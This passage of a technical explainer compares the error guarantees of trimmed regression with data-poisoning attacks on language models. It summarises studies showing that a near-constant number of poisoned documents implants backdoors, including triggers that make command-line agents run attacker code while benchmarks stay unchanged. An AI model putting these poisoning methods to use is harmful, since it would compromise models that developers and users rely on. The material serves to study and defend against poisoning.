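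If the true relationship may not be linear, we can redefine β\* as the coefficients that minimise the expected squared error on clean data. These exist whenever the variances are finite, but the leftover "noise" then includes any curvature in the relationship and so depends on the features. *Robust Linear Regression* (2020) gives a result that allows the noise to depend on the features in any way.

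Allowing for a wrong model weakens the error bound because the noise may then depend on the features. Suppose the noise and the features each have k finite moments. If they are independent, their product also has k finite moments, and a share ε of the rows can contribute at most order $\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ to the average product. If they are dependent, the product is only certain to have k/2 finite moments, and the limit becomes $\varepsilon^{1-2/k}$. With k = 4 and 1% poisoning, the limits are 0.032 and 0.1, so this part of the error roughly triples, ignoring constants. The redefined β\* also depends on the distribution of the clean features. If next year's crawl contains more pages of one kind, the best linear approximation to the same curve will be a different line.

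## Attacks that need a fixed number of documents

In the error bounds for trimming, the term for the attacker's effect shrinks as ε, the planted share of the data, gets smaller. An attacker who can plant only a few hundred documents should therefore become less dangerous as training sets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models and found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

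### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model used 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. Every dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

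The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack did not work.

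The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If 0.00016% of the rows in a regression with Gaussian data were planted, the error limit for exact LTS would be about 0.006σ.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch (the examples used for a single update of the weights). The researchers suspect that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to succeed.

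Fine-tuning gave similar results. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones before it switched language more than 80% of the time. According to the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach the same 80%, but they warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold cut the required number from 90 to 20.

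*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of attacks on models that match images with text, credits a 2022 paper by Carlini and Terzis with the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. In its experiments, attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off.

### Clean training after the poison

Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned first on poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then on 100,000 clean examples. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

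Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the training directly opposed the implanted behaviour, so a developer would need to know roughly what to train against.

The study did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether complex behaviours require more poisoned documents. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier systems, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier system steal data.

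### Harder behaviours need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both open questions. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. Only the pretraining data contained poison. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's code.

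When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned and the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three had the same data, so the difference comes from model size. Clean training after the poisoning had little effect, as the largest model's rate was already 92.0% after the first of the three post-training stages. Unlike the simulated alignment of Pythia, this training did not target the implanted behaviour.

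A rare string worked much less well as the trigger, with a rate of 10.5%. Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for this trigger to 2,500 documents, which is a two-hundredth of the original amount but ten times the number in the gibberish attack. The backdoor rarely worked in the single run with this amount. Its rate was 1.4%, compared with 20% in a run with the full amount and zero on the same tasks without the trigger.

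Fine-tuning studies also find that the required number varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to make a four-billion-parameter agent secretly call a tool. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, although 750 was 49% of the smallest dataset, and backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger required several strings to appear together. Training on 10,000 examples sometimes failed to install the backdoor when the trigger had nine strings, and usually failed when it had ten.

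Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor needed at least 23 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 in one with 7 billion. For a fixed model and task, the number of poisoned examples again seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, 100 poisoned examples made one model reveal 6.5% to 7.5% of the targeted training data almost word for word, whether the dataset had 2,500 examples or 10,000.

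Draganov and colleagues, however, found that the share of poisoned examples determined the strength of their hidden-preference attack. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) finds that models learn ordinary facts only above a threshold frequency, which falls as a power of model size. The pretraining results may therefore have another explanation. If a model ten times larger can learn facts that are ten times rarer, and it trains on ten times as much text, it needs the same number of documents even though frequency is what matters. The runs with half and double the data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but they cover only a fourfold range of data at the two smaller model sizes. The fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the model fixed while the amount of data varied a hundredfold.

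### A rare feature in a billion rows

Trimmed regression can fail in a similar way without contradicting any of its guarantees. Suppose a billion clean rows follow a linear model with Gaussian noise, and one feature equals 1 in k = 100 of them and 0 in the rest. An attacker plants 101 rows in which this feature is 1 and the response is exactly c above its true regression value. The analyst knows how many rows the attacker planted and trims 101 rows.

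There are then three main options for the exact fit. The last column compares the kept loss with the loss of the true coefficients on the clean rows.

| Rows the fit drops | Shift in the rare coefficient | Change in kept loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 101 planted rows | 0 | 0 |
| The 100 clean rows with the feature, and the noisiest other row | c | −138σ² |
| The 101 noisiest rows without the feature | about c/2 | 50c² − 3,060σ² |

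Dropping the clean rows always gives a lower trimmed loss than dropping the planted ones, because the planted rows fit perfectly and the clean ones contain noise. Keeping both groups gives the lowest loss only while c is below about 7.6σ. For any larger shift, the fit keeps all the planted rows, discards every clean row that contradicts them, and moves the coefficient by the full c. Ordinary least squares would move it by about c/2. With a trillion clean rows, and the feature still in 100 of them, the threshold would rise only to about 9.2σ.

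Trimming more rows makes the attack easier. If the analyst trims 1% of the data, or ten million rows, about 86 planted rows are enough for a large shift. Dropping all 100 clean rows then adds less to the trimmed loss, because the rows the fit keeps in their place are less noisy.

This does not violate the error bound for exact LTS, because the bound does not cover a feature that loses all its curvature when 101 clean rows are removed.

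A limit on average error would not protect the rare coefficient either. For Gaussian features at this poisoning rate, α is 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ and z is 5.325, which gives T = 3.06 × 10⁻⁶ and an error limit of 0.00175σ. Suppose the root mean squared prediction error on the clean rows did satisfy that limit. Only one clean row in ten million contains the rare feature, so a shift of c in its coefficient contributes

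$$c\sqrt{\frac{100}{10^9}}=0.000316\,c$$

to the average. The limit therefore permits a shift of 5.5σ. A test on a million random clean rows would probably miss even a much larger shift, since the chance that any of them contains the feature is only about 10%.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study average damage in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. In their pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text grew roughly as a power of ε. They explain this with a regression model in which each row involves only one of P features. With D rows and φ = P/D, a feature receives on average (1 − ε)/φ clean rows and ε/φ planted ones. For a billion rows and ten million features, that is about 100 clean rows per feature. If 101 planted rows fall on features at random, nearly all of them land on different features, each with about 100 clean rows. An attacker who chooses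 where they fall can put all 101 on the same feature. The theory averages over features, so it does not bound the error on the worst one.

### When clean data do not contain the trigger

A made-up trigger phrase is an extreme case of a rare feature, because no clean row contains it. To compare the cases, let m planted rows have the value a for one feature and responses shifted by c, and let S be the sum of that feature's squared values over the clean rows. Ignoring noise and the other features, least squares chooses the coefficient b that minimises

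$$S\,b^2+m\,(c-ab)^2,$$

so the prediction for a row with the trigger moves by

$$ab=c\,\frac{ma^2}{S+ma^2}.$$

If no clean row contains the trigger, S is zero and a single planted row moves the prediction by c. If the trigger is a feature that equals 1 in k clean rows, S is k and the attacker needs on the order of k rows. The size of the dataset doesn't matter in either case. But if the clean rows have variance s² in the trigger's direction, S is about ns² and the result depends on the attacker's share of the data.

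Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a classifier in this last situation. When a linear model trains on a poisoned share π, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$, which agrees with the formula above. Their second model can also learn a squared feature that detects the trigger, and its required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/4}$. If a developer dilutes the same poisoned examples with 20 times as much clean data, the trigger must be about 4.5 times as strong for the linear model but only 2.1 times as strong for the second. In both models, accuracy on clean data changes only by order π².

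Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the language-model results. It explains why dilution might protect less than a linear analysis predicts, but it doesn't explain why the required number of documents would stay constant, because at any fixed trigger strength the attack still weakens as the poisoned share of the data falls.

Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but a copy of the model instructed to answer in German had written them for a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the instruction, it answered him in German 72% of the time and still never used German with anyone else. When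 they used general instruction data instead of the clean lists, the model never used German.

Their explanation is a ridge regression with two coefficients, u for the task and v for the trigger. The $n_p$ poisoned examples contain both features and have the response 1, while the $n_c$ clean examples contain only the task and have the response 0. The fit minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(n_c+\lambda_u)\,u^2+\lambda_v v^2,$$

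where $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_v$ are penalties that keep the model close to its starting point. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_v/n_p+\lambda_v/(n_c+\lambda_u)}.$$

Clarke and colleagues assume that $\lambda_u$ is much smaller than $\lambda_v$, because the task is a larger part of the prompt than a name. They illustrate this with $\lambda_u = 50$, $\lambda_v = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples. Without clean data, v is only 0.03, since the less heavily penalized task coefficient absorbs the effect. With 100,000 clean examples, the task can no longer explain the response, and v rises to 0.76. More clean data cannot push v above 0.77, and this ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

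This model is deliberately simple. It doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can implant the trait without clean data, as happened with another language model. It also fails to predict that adding more clean data would weaken the effect again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The experiments still matter for filtering, because the poisoned examples would have appeared harmless if tested alone.

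### Where the regression analogy stops

The attacks on regression and language models are most alike in that both cause harm only on inputs that ordinary tests rarely or never include. The poisoned four-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

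The number of poisoned examples an attack needs differs between regression and language models. In plain regression, one planted row is enough to set a coefficient that no clean row affects, but 100 documents failed to implant the gibberish backdoor in a language model. Language models learn through many small updates, so the learning rate and the order of the data matter, whereas a least-squares fit doesn't depend on the order of its rows. In one fine-tuning experiment, 20 poisoned examples could implant a backdoor at the start of training but not at the end.

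Clean rows in which a feature is zero also add nothing to the gradient for its coefficient, yet clean text without the trigger gradually weakened the backdoor in Pythia. A language model has no separate coefficient for each phrase, and the weights that respond to a trigger also process other text. Phrases similar to the trigger sometimes made the model switch languages too, until further clean training corrected this.

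Language models also don't settle contradictions by simple majority. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer the correct answer when their training data contain contradictions. Its main experiments use corpora in which each problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. So 101 false documents need not outweigh 100 true ones, especially if the true ones agree with everything else the model has learned. Poisoned documents that use a meaningless trigger don't face this opposition, because no clean documents contradict what they teach about the trigger.

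The language-model experiments also used no trimming, so they do not show whether a trimmed loss would keep the poisoned documents during pretraining.

### Guarantees for counts and for rare inputs

Limiting the number of planted rows is not enough to give an error guarantee for every rare feature. The clean rows with the feature must also outnumber the planted rows because, as with the minority source, no method can tell from the data alone which of two conflicting groups is genuine.

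When the clean rows containing a feature far outnumber the planted rows, exact LTS limits the error in that feature's coefficient. With 101 planted rows, a billion clean ones and otherwise Gaussian data, the coefficient of a feature that occurs in 1,000 clean rows can be wrong by at most about 1.8σ. For a feature in 100,000 clean rows, the limit is about 0.18σ. The analyst would have to report a separate limit for each feature, based on how often it occurs.

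An analyst who fears m planted rows could also delete every feature that occurs in 2m rows or fewer. Each remaining feature would have more clean rows than planted ones. To guard against 250 planted rows, the analyst would lose every feature that occurs in 500 rows or fewer, including those that carry genuine information about rare diseases or little-known people.

The lasso can have a similar effect. With a billion rows, 2,000 features and the penalty that the repaired version of Zuo's theorem gives without trimming, the lasso sets the coefficient of a trigger with a 10σ shift to zero unless the attacker plants about 15,000 rows. This threshold grows with the square root of the total number of rows. However, this protection depends on leaving the feature columns unscaled. If the analyst first scales every column to the same mean square, a single planted row can move the prediction for the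 trigger by about 5σ.

A language model has no list of features from which a developer could delete the rare ones. An attacker can build a trigger from common words in an unusual order, and the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with phrase length.

Any guarantee stated in terms of the number of poisoned documents, m, also needs a credible upper limit on m. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. They consider this feasible with automated commenting, so 250 is not a safe upper limit.

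Voting certificates are already stated as a number of rows, and they apply to each prompt separately, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. Covering 250 inserted documents requires at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they would all have to agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 519 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models of about 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.
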